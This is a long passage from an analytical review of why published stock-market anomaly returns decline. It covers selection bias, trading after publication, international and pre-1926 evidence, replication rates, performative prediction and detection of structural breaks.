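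McLean and Pontiff's last premise implies that these returns should have survived. Either the returns came from mispricing and the papers' risk explanations were wrong, or the risks were real but the reward for them did not last. In the first case, the argument for informed trading still holds, but a published explanation can't be used to predict which returns will last.

Researchers also disagree about how much publication contributes to the decay. Shanaev and Ghimire (*Efficient Scholars*) followed ten well-known anomalies from 1926 to 2018 and found that academic attention, measured by counts of articles and citations, was the dominant factor in their decline. McLean and Pontiff, by contrast, had found that citations added little once they accounted for the publication date. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (*What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, 2023) found that most of the decay occurred around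 lasting jumps in market liquidity. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (*Have capital market anomalies attenuated in the recent era of high liquidity*, 2014) found that returns on prominent anomalies roughly halved after US exchanges began quoting prices in cents.

The two causes may have worked together, since funds can learn what to trade from a journal article and cheaper trading makes it worth doing. The correlations are good evidence that publication changed who held these stocks. It is far less certain how much of the decay publication caused, and the mined ratios suggest that McLean and Pontiff's figure of 32 points is too high. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann say in their conclusion, as reproduced by himaginary, that returns are too noisy to date the decay exactly, which makes the effect of publication hard to separate from that of technology.

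### How much return is left

Chen and Welch brought the record up to date in July 2026 with about 200 published anomalies. They split the returns at the end of 2005 and also repeated the exercise without the smallest firms, keeping those that make up the top 90% of total market value, or close to the 3,000 largest. The median anomaly earned the following, in basis points a month before trading costs:

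| Period | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 (99% of anomalies positive) | 26 (92% positive) |
| After 2005 | 19 (80% positive) | 7 (67% positive) |

The split is by calendar date, so the later row includes some anomalies that journals had not yet published in 2006. Among all stocks, the mean after 2005 was 25 basis points, close to the 26.4 that McLean and Pontiff found after publication. Leaving out small firms, which had always accounted for most of the return, lowers the mean to 7 basis points.

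The median fell by 73% among larger stocks and by 60% among all stocks, which fits the expectation that a market response should be strongest where trading is cheap. In basis points, however, the median fell less among larger stocks (19) than among all stocks (29). McLean and Pontiff used basis points in their tests of arbitrage costs, which may be one reason they found so little difference in the falls. Falck and colleagues measured the share of the Sharpe ratio that each anomaly kept, and found bigger losses for anomalies that trade large companies.

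Few investors could have earned even these returns. Chen and Welch cite earlier work by Chen and Mihail Velikov, who found that the average anomaly lost about one basis point a month after 2005, net of trading costs, but earned about four with the most careful execution. Those figures cover all stocks, where returns before costs are higher. Investors also have to decide how much money to put into an anomaly without knowing its later returns. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) reports that when allocations were based only on data from before publication, the average gain after publication was close to zero and not statistically significant.

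### Predictions that change their own data

In computer science, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of environments that respond to predictions. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Its examples include stock prices and bank loans. When a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it judges them risky, the high rate makes default more likely.

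In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ faces a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results when people deploy the model θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The usual remedy for changing data is retraining, which means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced:

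θ(next) = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θ(current))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helps cause produces the same model. In a hypothetical market, a strategy would earn 60 basis points a month if nobody traded on it, and investors trade in proportion to the return they predict. A predicted return of θ therefore produces an actual return of 60 − kθ, where k measures how strongly trading moves prices. With k = 0.5, a model trained on data from before anyone used the strategy predicts 60, and the strategy then earns 30. After retraining on that result, the model predicts 30, investors trade less, and the strategy earns 45. The next results are 37.5 and 41.25, and the sequence settles at 40, where the prediction matches the outcome.

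With k = 1.5, the same procedure never settles. The strategy earns −30, then 105, then −97.5, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. They also show that retraining may not converge if any of these conditions fails.

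A stable model need not be the best one. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts a coin toss from a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and the prediction partly influences the toss. The chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.1θX, and the model predicts 0.5 + θX. Without the feedback term, the best θ would be 0.2. With it, the stable value is about 0.22, but performative risk is lowest at 0.25, because a more extreme prediction also makes the coin more predictable. Retraining does not find that value because it treats each new batch of data as given.

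The framework also defines more precisely two terms in the decomposition of a fall in returns. The market response, *a*, is the return lost in moving from the distribution in which nobody uses the strategy to the one in which investors do. Changed conditions, *c*, are changes in the map D itself. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map is fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different dates gives the same distribution, which sets *c* to zero. In real markets the map is not fixed. Real markets also have many decision-makers, so other people's trades may eliminate the return for the person who discovered the strategy. And a test on returns from before anyone traded the strategy, however many decades it covers, contains no information about D(θ) once investors have adopted it.

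### Why decay does not identify crowding

Investors call a strategy crowded when many of them hold the same positions. It is tempting to infer crowding from a smooth decline in returns, and Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, shows with a small model why the inference fails. There are N identical traders, and the strategy would earn *g* per dollar if none of them traded. Trader i invests an amount qᵢ, and together they invest Q, which lowers the return to *g* − γQ, where γ is the price impact of each dollar. Trader i's profit is therefore:

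profit = qᵢ × (*g* − γQ)

Each trader chooses the most profitable amount, taking the others' choices as given. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives *g* − γQ − γqᵢ = 0. Since all the traders are alike, Q = Nqᵢ, and so qᵢ = *g* / (γ(N + 1)). The return that remains after they have all traded is:

remaining return = *g* / (N + 1)

One trader leaves half of the original return, and five leave a sixth. But the same decline can occur with no new traders at all, if the opportunity itself shrinks. Two invented histories, in basis points a month, give identical returns:

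| Year | Traders arrive | Opportunity shrinks | Remaining return in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g* = 60, N = 1 | *g* = 60, N = 1 | 30 |
| 2 | *g* = 60, N = 2 | *g* = 40, N = 1 | 20 |
| 3 | *g* = 60, N = 5 | *g* = 20, N = 1 | 10 |

Any pattern of returns over time that new traders could cause could also be caused by shrinking opportunities. Researchers therefore cannot determine which was the cause by fitting a better curve or collecting a longer record of returns.

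Trading can also distort the returns researchers use to estimate the decline. As new investors bid up the favoured stocks, existing holders make a one-off gain, so a strategy may do well while its future return is shrinking. Penasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, estimates that decay makes the measured abnormal return on commonly studied anomalies differ from the true one by about 1.4% a year, or 12 basis points a month. This difference is almost as large as the entire post-sample fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff found.

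Some analysts also use a strategy's shortfall from its expected decay curve as a warning of crashes. Lee simulated random returns without any traders and defined a crash as any month in the worst tenth. Months in which the trailing 36-month Sharpe ratio was negative were 1.6 times as likely to be crash months as the rest, because the 36 months included the crash month, which pulled the ratio down. For crashes in the following month, the difference disappeared. On US data from 2015 to 2024, adding the shortfall to a simple forecasting model made its crash predictions slightly worse.

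The same problem arises for any deployed model whose data start to change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect when a model's own predictions caused the change. For markets, Lee argues that identifying crowding requires independent measurements of who owns what. Trading volume in exchange-traded funds does not qualify, because shares can change hands many times without changing how much money follows the strategy. McLean and Pontiff's short-interest figures come closer because they record actual positions, but they cover only the short side and do not show why investors took those positions.

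## The same strategies in other countries and earlier periods

Returns from other countries and earlier decades can help to show whether a strategy's returns fell because of luck in the original sample, imitation by other traders, or changed conditions. Any part of the original returns that came from luck should be missing from every other sample, whether it comes from Germany or from the 1930s. Imitation requires traders who know of the strategy and can act on it, so its effects should be missing in the decades before the study appeared and in countries where the trades are hard to make.

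Three of the invented histories in the background section share one US record. If the strategy's true return is the same in every country and period, they imply different returns elsewhere, in basis points a month:

| Setting | Lucky sample | Imitation by traders | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, before the original sample | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| US, original sample | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| US, after publication | 25 | 25 | 25 |
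| Abroad, during the original sample | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Abroad, after publication | 25 | 60, or 25 if traders can act there too | 60, or 25 if the change was worldwide |

A strategy's true returns may differ between countries and periods, for instance because accounting rules differ. Stock markets also move together, so a strategy's lucky years in the US may also have been lucky in Canada. Foreign returns from the same years are then only partly independent evidence.

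### Thirty-nine stock markets

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, rebuilt 241 published anomalies in the US and 38 other stock markets, with returns from 1980 to 2015. Eighty of the anomalies came from McLean and Pontiff's collection. Using the same long-short design within each country, Jacobs and Müller found these average returns, in basis points a month:

| Market and weighting | In-sample | Post-sample | Post-publication |
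|---|---|---|---|
| US, all stocks weighted equally | 74 | 47 | 29 |
| Other markets, all stocks weighted equally | 37 to 48 | 44 to 60 | 42 to 56 |
| US, stocks weighted by market value | 49 | 31 | 16 |
| Other markets, stocks weighted by market value | 25 to 38 | 24 to 43 | 20 to 37 |

The ranges cover several groups of countries and two ways of averaging across them. With equal weights, a regression like McLean and Pontiff's estimated the US decline at 38% post-sample and 62% post-publication, compared with 26% and 58% in their study. In the other markets combined, the change after publication ranged from a fall of 5 basis points to a rise of 15.

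No single foreign market had a reliable decline either. Only China had a statistically significant decline after publication, and only when stocks were weighted by market value. Testing 38 countries with two weighting schemes gives 76 tests, and chance alone should produce about two significant declines at the 5% level.

Jacobs and Müller conclude that traders, rather than luck in the original samples, caused most of the US decline. They argue this partly because foreign returns held steady after the original samples ended, but that is weak evidence against luck. Researchers had discovered the vast majority of these anomalies in US data, so luck had done little to inflate the foreign returns. Even if the US results had been pure luck, foreign returns would have held steady, as in the first column of the invented example.

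After publication, the same anomalies earned 42 to 56 basis points abroad and 29 in the US. If US returns had fallen only because the original results were partly luck, foreign and US returns should be about equal.

Jacobs and Müller estimate that, after the original samples ended, returns in the major foreign markets were about two thirds of the US in-sample return of 74 basis points, or about 49. If the true US return was also 49, *s* accounted for 25 of the 45 basis points that the US return lost, and traders and changed conditions removed the other 20.

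Jacobs and Müller treat the missing third as an approximate upper limit on selection bias, because part of it may have another cause. Researchers had looked for traits that work in the US, and some of these may truly work less well elsewhere. The bias could exceed this limit if the true return is higher abroad than in the US, which is possible where mispricing is harder to trade away. Chen and Zimmermann's estimate of about 12% is well below the limit.

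The comparison also cannot separate the effect of publication from the effects of changes that happened only in the US, such as US exchanges' switch to prices in cents. Foreign markets are a useful control only for worldwide changes. The foreign returns therefore fit the view that cheaper trading caused the decay about as well as they fit McLean and Pontiff's view that publication did.

### Why traders might have stayed at home

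A fund that reads about an anomaly in an American journal could try it in London or Tokyo. To explain why few did, Jacobs and Müller propose that barriers between countries segment the world's markets. Short selling is generally harder outside the US, and currency risk, investment mandates and poorer data may also keep funds away.

Large companies are a good test of whether trading barriers explain the difference between US and foreign results, since they are the easiest foreign stocks to trade. Jacobs and Müller repeated their analysis using only companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), about $2.6 billion in 2015. With equal weights, the US return fell by 66% after publication, from 31 basis points. The foreign return changed by only 5 basis points, up or down depending on the method. If barriers explain the difference, they must limit trading even in large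 foreign companies.

Traders may also have ignored foreign anomalies because the returns were lower to begin with. To allow for this, Jacobs and Müller kept only anomalies that had earned at least 50 basis points in-sample both in the US and abroad, and whose US and foreign returns differed by less than 25 basis points. Foreign returns on these anomalies also fell after publication, but the fall was statistically reliable in only three of twelve versions of the test. Among the larger companies, weighted equally, foreign returns fell by 25% to 38%, compared with 76% to 82% in the US.

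The matching selects anomalies that did well abroad, so their foreign in-sample returns partly reflect luck, some of which should disappear afterwards. Part of the 25% to 38% may therefore be selection bias from the matching.

Evidence on short selling supports the idea of barriers more directly. In countries where short selling was feasible, the change in returns after publication was about 15 basis points more negative than elsewhere.

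Jacobs and Müller also found higher returns for anomalies whose stocks are risky to trade. An anomaly with idiosyncratic risk one standard deviation above average earned 24 basis points more in-sample in the US. They argue that luck should not depend on trading costs. Luck could still produce the pattern in the US sample, because a volatile strategy needs a higher average return to reach the same t-statistic and so get published. But selection in US data cannot easily explain why the pattern also held in the major foreign markets after publication, where the extra return was 8 or 17 basis points depending on the method.

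### From 35% to 82%

An average can hide many failures, so Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) counted them in *Replicating Anomalies*. Of the 452 anomalies they tested, 65% had t-statistics below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to account for the number of tests, 82% failed.

Hou and colleagues limited the influence of the smallest firms by weighting stocks by market value and using only NYSE firms to set the dividing lines between high and low values of a trait. In a 2018 version of their study with 447 anomalies, they found that 66% also failed within the original sample periods, so later decay was not the main reason for the failures.

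Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, began with the same 35% success rate and reached 82.4% in a series of steps. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Step | Success rate | Anomalies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% | |
| New US dataset and portfolio design | 55.6% | 85 of 153 |
| Only anomalies that the original study found significant | 61.3% | 73 of 119 |
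| Returns adjusted for market exposure | 82.4% | 98 of 119 |
| Higher hurdle for many tests | 75.6% | 90 of 119 |
| Bayesian model, US data | 82.4% | 98 of 119 |
| Bayesian model, worldwide returns | 82.4% | 98 of 119 |

The success rate rose by 20 percentage points, to 55.6%, because of ordinary, defensible choices about data and design. Jensen and colleagues used a longer sample and added 15 anomalies. They capped the weight of the largest firms and compared the top and bottom thirds of stocks, where Hou and colleagues had compared the top and bottom tenths. They also counted each trait once, whereas Hou and colleagues had counted some traits several times, with holding periods of one, six and twelve months.

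Removing 34 anomalies that the original studies had not found significant seems fair, because there was no significant result to replicate. It raises the replication rate by less than six percentage points, since 12 of the 34 passed the test anyway.

### What an adjusted return measures

The step from 61.3% to 82.4% replaces the long-short return with its alpha. Alpha is the part of a return that the strategy's exposure to the overall market does not explain. In the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a standard theory of risk and return, an investment should earn more than cash only in proportion to its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. Alpha is what remains:

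alpha = average return − beta × the market's average return above cash

Suppose a strategy buys stable stocks and shorts volatile ones, so that its beta is −0.5. If the market earns 60 basis points a month more than cash, the CAPM predicts that the strategy will return −30 basis points a month. If it earned zero instead, its alpha would be 30 basis points a month. Hou and colleagues would count it as a failure, while Jensen and colleagues would count it as a success if the alpha were estimated precisely enough.

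Both counts are reasonable, but they measure different things. Someone who held only this strategy would have earned nothing beyond the return on cash, while someone who already owned the stock market could have used it to reduce risk without giving up return. Jensen and colleagues argue that economic theory requires alpha, because an anomaly is by definition a return that market risk does not explain. Even so, the net gain of 25 anomalies at this step comes from changing the quantity tested, not from new evidence that the long-short returns were higher than Hou and colleagues had found.

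### Borrowing strength across anomalies and countries

A conventional correction for testing many anomalies raises the required t-statistic to about 2.7 and lowers the success rate to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model, which combines a starting assumption with the data. They assume that alphas are zero on average and shrink every estimate toward zero, much as the shrinkage rule does. The model also lets related anomalies inform each other:

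alpha of an anomaly in one region = theme part + trait part + local part

The theme part is common to similar anomalies, such as different ways of measuring whether a stock is cheap, and there are 13 such themes. The trait part is common to the same anomaly in different regions, and the local part belongs to one anomaly in one region. How much the alphas vary in the data determines how much weight each part gets.

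The simplest case has one anomaly, two markets and the same true alpha in both. The best estimate of that alpha is then:

estimate = *k* × average of the two measured alphas

*k* = 1 / [1 + (SE² / τ²) × (1 + ρ) / 2]

SE is the standard error in each market, τ is the standard deviation of true alphas across anomalies, and ρ is the correlation between the chance errors in the two markets. Suppose the measured alpha is 60 basis points in the US and 40 abroad, and SE and τ are both 20:

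| Evidence | Estimated alpha | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US only | 30 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| US and abroad, ρ = 0 | 33 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| US and abroad, ρ = 0.5 | 29 | 13.1 | 2.2 |

Jensen and colleagues count an anomaly as replicated if this ratio is above 1.96. If the errors are independent, the foreign result makes the evidence much stronger even though the foreign alpha is lower, but a correlation of 0.5 between the errors removes most of that benefit. Data from 93 countries therefore provide much less evidence than 93 independent tests would.

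Foreign data can also weaken the evidence for an anomaly. For an anomaly based on growth in firms' book equity (the accounting value of shareholders' stake), the estimated US alpha was 22 basis points with US data only and 13 once the model included other regions. The uncertainty shrank from 9.5 to 7.7 basis points, but the ratio of alpha to uncertainty still dropped from 2.3 to 1.7, below the threshold.

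The final 82.4% uses worldwide returns, with each country weighted by the market value of its stocks. This gives a large weight to the US, which made up about 42% of world market value on average in Jacobs and Müller's data. The worldwide rate is therefore partly based on the market in which researchers discovered most of the anomalies. Separate tests without the Bayesian model gave lower success rates outside the US. The alphas themselves were of similar size, so Jensen and colleagues attribute the lower rates mainly to shorter samples, which begin in 1986 for most developed countries.

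### A replicated anomaly may no longer work

Every rate in the table from 55.6% onward uses an anomaly's whole history, including the months of data in which the original researchers discovered it. A strategy that earned 60 basis points for 40 years and then nothing for 15 would still average 44 basis points, and could easily pass. The success rates of 77% to 80% that Jensen and colleagues found among the largest US companies also cover the full record, so they are compatible with Chen and Welch's median of only 7 basis points after 2005.

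Jensen and colleagues found that the average alpha fell from 49 basis points in-sample to 26 afterwards, a decline of 47%. They point out that shrinkage predicts some decline even for real anomalies. But their model predicts about 9 extra basis points of alpha outside the sample for every extra 10 in-sample. They found 5.7 in the years before the original sample and only 2.6 in the years after it.

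Both figures are well above zero, so luck alone cannot explain the in-sample alphas. The gap between them is consistent with a market response, since traders could pursue the strongest anomalies only after someone had found them, but changed conditions could also have produced it. Jensen and colleagues accept that data mining or arbitrage may have reduced the highest alphas.

### Accounting anomalies before 1963

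A backward test removes the effect of publication completely, because no one can trade on a study that does not yet exist. The difficulty is finding old data that the original researchers did not use. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017), in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, collected company accounts from the Moody's manuals, which reach back to 1918. They used them to follow 36 accounting anomalies through returns from 1926 to 2016. The averages, in basis points a month, were:

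| Measure | Before the original sample | In-sample | After the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-short return | 8 | 29 | 9 |
| Alpha, adjusted for market exposure | 15 | 34 | 17 |
| Alpha, also adjusted for size and value | 17 | 27 | 12 |

The long-short return was about 70% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it, and the alpha adjusted for market exposure was 50% to 60% lower. If traders had caused the later decline, returns before the sample period should have been at least as high as those during it, because trading was more expensive in the 1920s and mispricing should have been harder to remove. Linnainmaa and Roberts conclude that most of these anomalies probably result from data snooping, their term for selection bias.

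The alpha in the last row was about a third lower before the original sample than during it, and more than half lower afterward. Traders could therefore account for more of the later decline in this row than in the others.

Changed conditions are another possible explanation, since the economy of 1930 differed greatly from that of 1980. Linnainmaa and Roberts tested this by extending the original samples backward by only a few years. The study of the asset-growth anomaly, for example, used data from 1968 to 2003, so they added 1963 to 1967. Across the anomalies, the added months earned 15 basis points less than the in-sample average of 30. Changed conditions could explain this only if different anomalies had started working at different times, each close to the start of its own study's sample.

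Linnainmaa and Roberts also repeated McLean and Pontiff's correlation test, which had shown published anomalies moving together, on the years before the anomalies' original samples. They found a nearly identical pattern, although no investor could have been responding to the research in those years. They suggest a statistical cause: the average of a small group of anomalies is a noisy measure of the movements that all anomalies share. This result makes the correlations much weaker evidence that publication changed who held the stocks.

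### How comparable are the early firms?

Davies, discussing *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, accepted that data snooping had produced some anomalies but questioned the early data. The early accounts covered 345 firms in 1925 and 721 in 1960, and large firms were the most likely to have usable records. He proposed drawing 700 firms at random from the later period, when the anomalies are known to work, and checking how often the anomalies would still appear.

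The objection is serious because most anomalies are stronger among small firms. For the asset-growth anomaly, Linnainmaa and Roberts had roughly 70 to 110 stocks in each small-firm portfolio before 1963 and 640 to 850 afterwards. The later portfolios include many companies from the American and NASDAQ exchanges, which the returns data cover only from 1962 and 1972 respectively. Leaving out the smallest stocks roughly halved Chen and Welch's median return through 2005, so a change in the mix of firms could explain a good part of why returns were lower in the earlier period.

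The missing small firms cannot easily explain all of the start-date results. In one version of that test, the added months began in July 1973, after the NASDAQ stocks had entered the data. The anomalies earned 24 basis points less in those months than their in-sample average of 31, the largest gap of any version. However, this estimate uses fewer anomalies, and its t-statistic is only −2.2.

Selection bias therefore looks larger for these accounting anomalies than the 12% Chen and Zimmermann found for anomalies in general. The 70% fall in raw returns probably overstates this bias, because the fall partly reflects a different set of firms.

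### US stocks from 1866 to 1926

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns before CRSP* (Baltussen, van Vliet and van Vliet, 2021) reached a much more favourable conclusion with even older data. It studied US stocks from 1866 to 1926, the year in which CRSP, the standard database of US stock returns, starts. It found sizeable returns from buying cheap stocks (value), recent winners (momentum), low-risk stocks, and stocks that tend to do well at a particular time of year (seasonality). Strategies based on size and on two kinds of reversal, in which past losers recover, had weak returns. On average, the returns were not materially lower than in the later data.

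An earlier version by Baltussen and colleagues describes a database of share prices, dividends and hand-collected market values for 1,488 major stocks. Students from Erasmus University and three researchers from the asset manager Robeco spent five years searching hundreds of financial newspapers for the figures, according to Investment Officer's *Momentum value and beta already existed 1866*.

The two teams tested mostly different strategies, so the disagreement with Linnainmaa and Roberts is smaller than it looks. Accruals and asset growth cannot be tested with a database of prices, dividends and market values. Linnainmaa and Roberts left momentum and short-term reversal out of their 36 anomalies, and describe both as robust.

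Linnainmaa and Roberts found that value, which appears in both studies, earned 44 basis points before its original sample, almost as much as the 46 it earned within it. But cheap stocks moved more with the market in the early period, and after adjusting for this, the alpha was only 10 basis points before the sample, compared with 51 within it. Whether value passes the backward test therefore depends on whether a researcher makes this adjustment.

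The choice of strategies also limits how far the favourable result generalises. By 2021, momentum and value were among the best-known patterns in finance, with long records in many markets. Their presence in 1866 is good evidence that they were not accidents of modern data. But few people would have spent five years searching old newspapers to test a typical anomaly from a list of 200, so we can infer little about such anomalies from this result.

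### Other early markets and commercial interests

Evidence from other early markets partly supports this result. *The cross-section of stock returns around the world in the early twentieth century* (Braggion, Driessen and Moore, 2025) examined nine markets between 1900 and 1925 and found strong momentum in almost all of them and no long-term reversal.

Size predicts returns poorly in the early data. *The Cross Section of Stock Returns before World War I* (Grossman and Shore, 2006) covers nearly all UK stocks from 1870 to 1913 and finds high returns only among extremely small companies. *Cross-sectional predictability of stock returns* (2014) finds no relation between returns and either size or beta on the Brussels exchange from 1873 to 1914. Each early market has few firms and uncertain records, but simple data errors are a less likely explanation because separately collected datasets agree.

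Independent confirmation is valuable because several researchers work for firms that profit if anomalies last. Two of the three researchers behind the 1866 database list positions at Northern Trust, an asset manager, and the third works at Robeco. Robeco's *Research on pre 1926 database reveals equity factors are eternal* (2021) described these returns as probably an "eternal" feature of financial markets. Kelly and Pedersen have positions at the investment firm AQR, and Davies presented his critique as an employee of Jacobs Levy, another investment firm.

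These ties are a reason to give more weight to findings that others can check, though they do not show that any result is wrong. Jensen and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone who doubts a step between 35% and 82.4% can change it and recalculate.

The ranking of strategies in recent US returns partly reverses the ranking in older data. Chen and Welch found that profitability was the only group of anomalies with a healthy median return among larger stocks after 2005, although luck could account for most of it. Yet Linnainmaa and Roberts found that buying profitable firms earned just 2 basis points a month from 1926 to 1963. Value and momentum, which did well from 1866 to 1926, have been close to worthless as groups among larger US stocks since 2005. Sixty years of old data can show that a strategy was not a statistical accident, but few, if any, investors in those years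 were trading on the published finding.

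## Regime shifts and spurious features

A strategy can pass a test on decades of old or foreign returns and still fail next year because conditions change. The decomposition of a fall in returns combines all such changes into one term, *c*, but a remedy for one kind of change can be useless against another.

### Three kinds of change

A strategy may predict an outcome, such as a stock's return, from inputs such as the firm's accounting ratios. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but the same inputs still imply the same expected outcome. For example, a recession may produce many firms with heavier losses than the strategy's designer saw. The strategy still works if its formula happens to fit those firms. If it doesn't, refitting it with data on more such firms would correct it.

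In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Firms with low accruals might stay just as common but stop earning higher returns. More data from the old regime would then give a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer holds.

The deployed strategy can also cause the change, as in the performative predictions discussed earlier. In that case, the old relation might have continued if nobody had acted on it.

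Several changes can affect one strategy at once. For the accruals rule, the inputs changed when accruals became less extreme, and the relation changed when there was a shift in how long accruals and cash flows persist.

Whether a shift changes only the inputs or also their relation to the label depends on which inputs one considers. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. If later photographs show camels on grass, the whole photograph still determines the correct label, so only the inputs have changed. But for a model that relies on the background, the relation between the background and the label has changed.

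The kind of shift affects which algorithms work. *OoD-Bench* (2022) compared algorithms on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by a different kind of shift, and found that algorithms that were strong on one kind had limitations on the other.

### Cheaper trading from 2001

The tick size is the smallest step by which a quoted share price can move. The New York Stock Exchange reduced it only twice in more than 200 years up to 2014, from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth in June 1997 and then to one cent in January 2001. After the switch to cents, known as decimalization, the average gap between buying and selling prices fell from 0.50% of the share price to 0.08%.

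Chordia and colleagues followed twelve anomalies, including accruals and momentum, from 1976 to 2011. An equal mix of the twelve long-short portfolios earned a monthly return of 77 basis points before decimalization and 40 afterwards. Its Sharpe ratio, apparently monthly, fell by almost two thirds, from 0.66 to 0.24. The ratio fell further than the return because volatility also rose by about two fifths.

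A firm's accruals do not depend on the tick size, so the change was mainly in the relation between the inputs and later returns. This probably happened because traders could now profit from smaller mispricings. The narrower bid-ask spread helped large funds less than it might seem, because the number of shares available at the quoted prices also fell, from about 10,000 to 2,800.

Chordia and colleagues also estimated each trait's premium, the extra return associated with a higher value of that trait when the other eleven are held fixed. Seven of the eleven premiums they could test shrank after publication, which is no better than chance, while all twelve shrank after decimalization. If the premiums moved independently, all twelve would shrink by chance only once in 4,096 cases. They are related, so the true probability is higher, but the comparison still favours trading costs over publication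 as the main cause.

The date is harder to establish because Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule against giving selected investors company news early, took effect in October 2000 and also reduced trading costs. When Chordia and colleagues split their data at the end of 1993 instead of January 2001, the combined return fell from 85 basis points to 46, almost the same percentage drop. They also fitted a smooth decline, in which the return took 12.8 years to fall to half its average. The data therefore support a decline over these decades much more strongly than a sudden break in January 2001.

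*Have Capital Market Anomalies Worldwide Attenuated in the Recent Era* (2018) retested the US finding with size, value, momentum and beta strategies in 21 developed markets. Its results cast doubt on that finding, although its test was narrower, covering four anomalies compared with twelve in the US study.

### What book value measures

A regime can also change because a familiar number comes to measure something else. Value strategies rank stocks by the ratio of book equity to market value. Consider two hypothetical firms, each with book equity of $400 million and a market value of $500 million, that each spend $100 million on equally promising projects. One buys machinery, which replaces the cash on its balance sheet, so its book equity stays at $400 million until the machinery starts to depreciate. The other pays for research, which US accounting rules generally treat as an expense in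 the same year, so its book equity falls to $300 million before tax.

If both market values stay at $500 million, the ratios are now 0.8 and 0.6. A value strategy would treat the research firm as the more expensive stock, although investors are paying the same price for what may be equally good assets. As firms put more of their money into research, software and brands, the ratio increasingly reflects the kind of investment a firm makes as well as how cheap its stock is.

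Linnainmaa and Roberts found that before the original sample periods, the accounting anomalies with reliable returns included several based on physical investment and on raising money from shareholders. After those periods, both groups had stopped working, and anomalies based on sales, earnings and total outside financing had reliable returns instead. Anomalies based on financial distress and accounting profitability worked in both eras. This change in which anomalies worked coincided with the move from physical to intangible capital and with a greater reliance on debt, but they did not test whether either development caused it.

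Linnainmaa and Roberts measured another change in the accounts. If every gain and loss passes through the income statement, book equity grows each year by earnings minus dividends. An analyst can then infer the firm's return on equity from the growth in book equity, and the result should match the reported figure. Regressing one on the other should give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.04 before 1963 and 0.71 afterwards. They attribute the fall to a growing number of transactions that bypass the income statement, such as some adjustments for foreign currencies, rather than to worse data.

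None of this proves that changes in accounting weakened the returns on value strategies. A direct test would be to recalculate book equity with research counted as an asset and check whether the returns recover.

### Strategies launched in good times

Sometimes a regime shift is only a return to normal. When banks and asset managers sell rule-based strategies to pension funds, they present a backtest, a hypothetical record made by applying the rules to past data. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compared the backtests of 1,726 such strategies with their results after launch. Annualised returns, adjusted to the same volatility, fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

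Liu then sorted the strategies into seven types, such as momentum and value, and compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type. After this adjustment, backtest performance barely predicted later returns. The backtests had mostly reflected how well the whole type was doing before launch. The decline was more than four percentage points larger for the fifth of strategies launched in the best conditions for their type than for the fifth launched in the worst.

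If banks tend to launch strategies after a good run, the results will disappoint even when later conditions are average. Part of the shortfall then comes from selection bias in the launch date, though in a record of returns it looks the same as a lasting change in the market. The data also omit strategies that banks designed but never launched, so the true decline from backtest to live trading may be larger. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

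### Detecting a break, and why it takes so long

A structural break is a lasting change in a relation, such as a drop in a strategy's mean return. If an analyst knows in advance when a break may have occurred, the simplest test compares the means on either side of that date:

t = (mean before − mean after) / √(SE before² + SE after²)

SE is the standard error of each mean. Suppose that the invented strategy from the background section, with its mean of 60 basis points a month and standard error of 16.7, stops working completely. For an expected t-statistic of 2, the denominator must equal 30, so the standard error of the later mean must be about 25. With a monthly standard deviation of 300 basis points, that takes 145 months, or about 12 years. Even then, the actual t-statistic has only about a 50% chance of exceeding 2.

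A partial failure is even harder to detect. If the mean return halves to 30 basis points, the expected t-statistic for the drop cannot exceed 30 / 16.7 = 1.8, however long the later record, because later data do not reduce the uncertainty about the original mean.

Usually nobody knows the date of the shift in advance, so the analyst tests every plausible date and keeps the one with the largest t-statistic. This is another search for the best of many results, so the hurdle has to rise from about 2 to about 3. For the strategy that stopped working, the expected t-statistic at the true date then takes about 60 years to reach the hurdle, instead of 12.

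An investor who monitors the strategy monthly can do better with a cumulative sum. Each month, the investor adds 30 basis points minus that month's return to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Thirty basis points is halfway between the mean monthly returns of the working strategy and the failed one. The total usually stays low while the strategy works and tends to climb after the strategy fails.

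The alarm threshold is hard to choose. By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 3,800 basis points produces a false alarm once in 50 years on average and takes about seven and a half years to detect the failure. Lowering it to about 2,100 reduces the delay to less than three and a half years, but the investor would then abandon a working strategy about once a decade.

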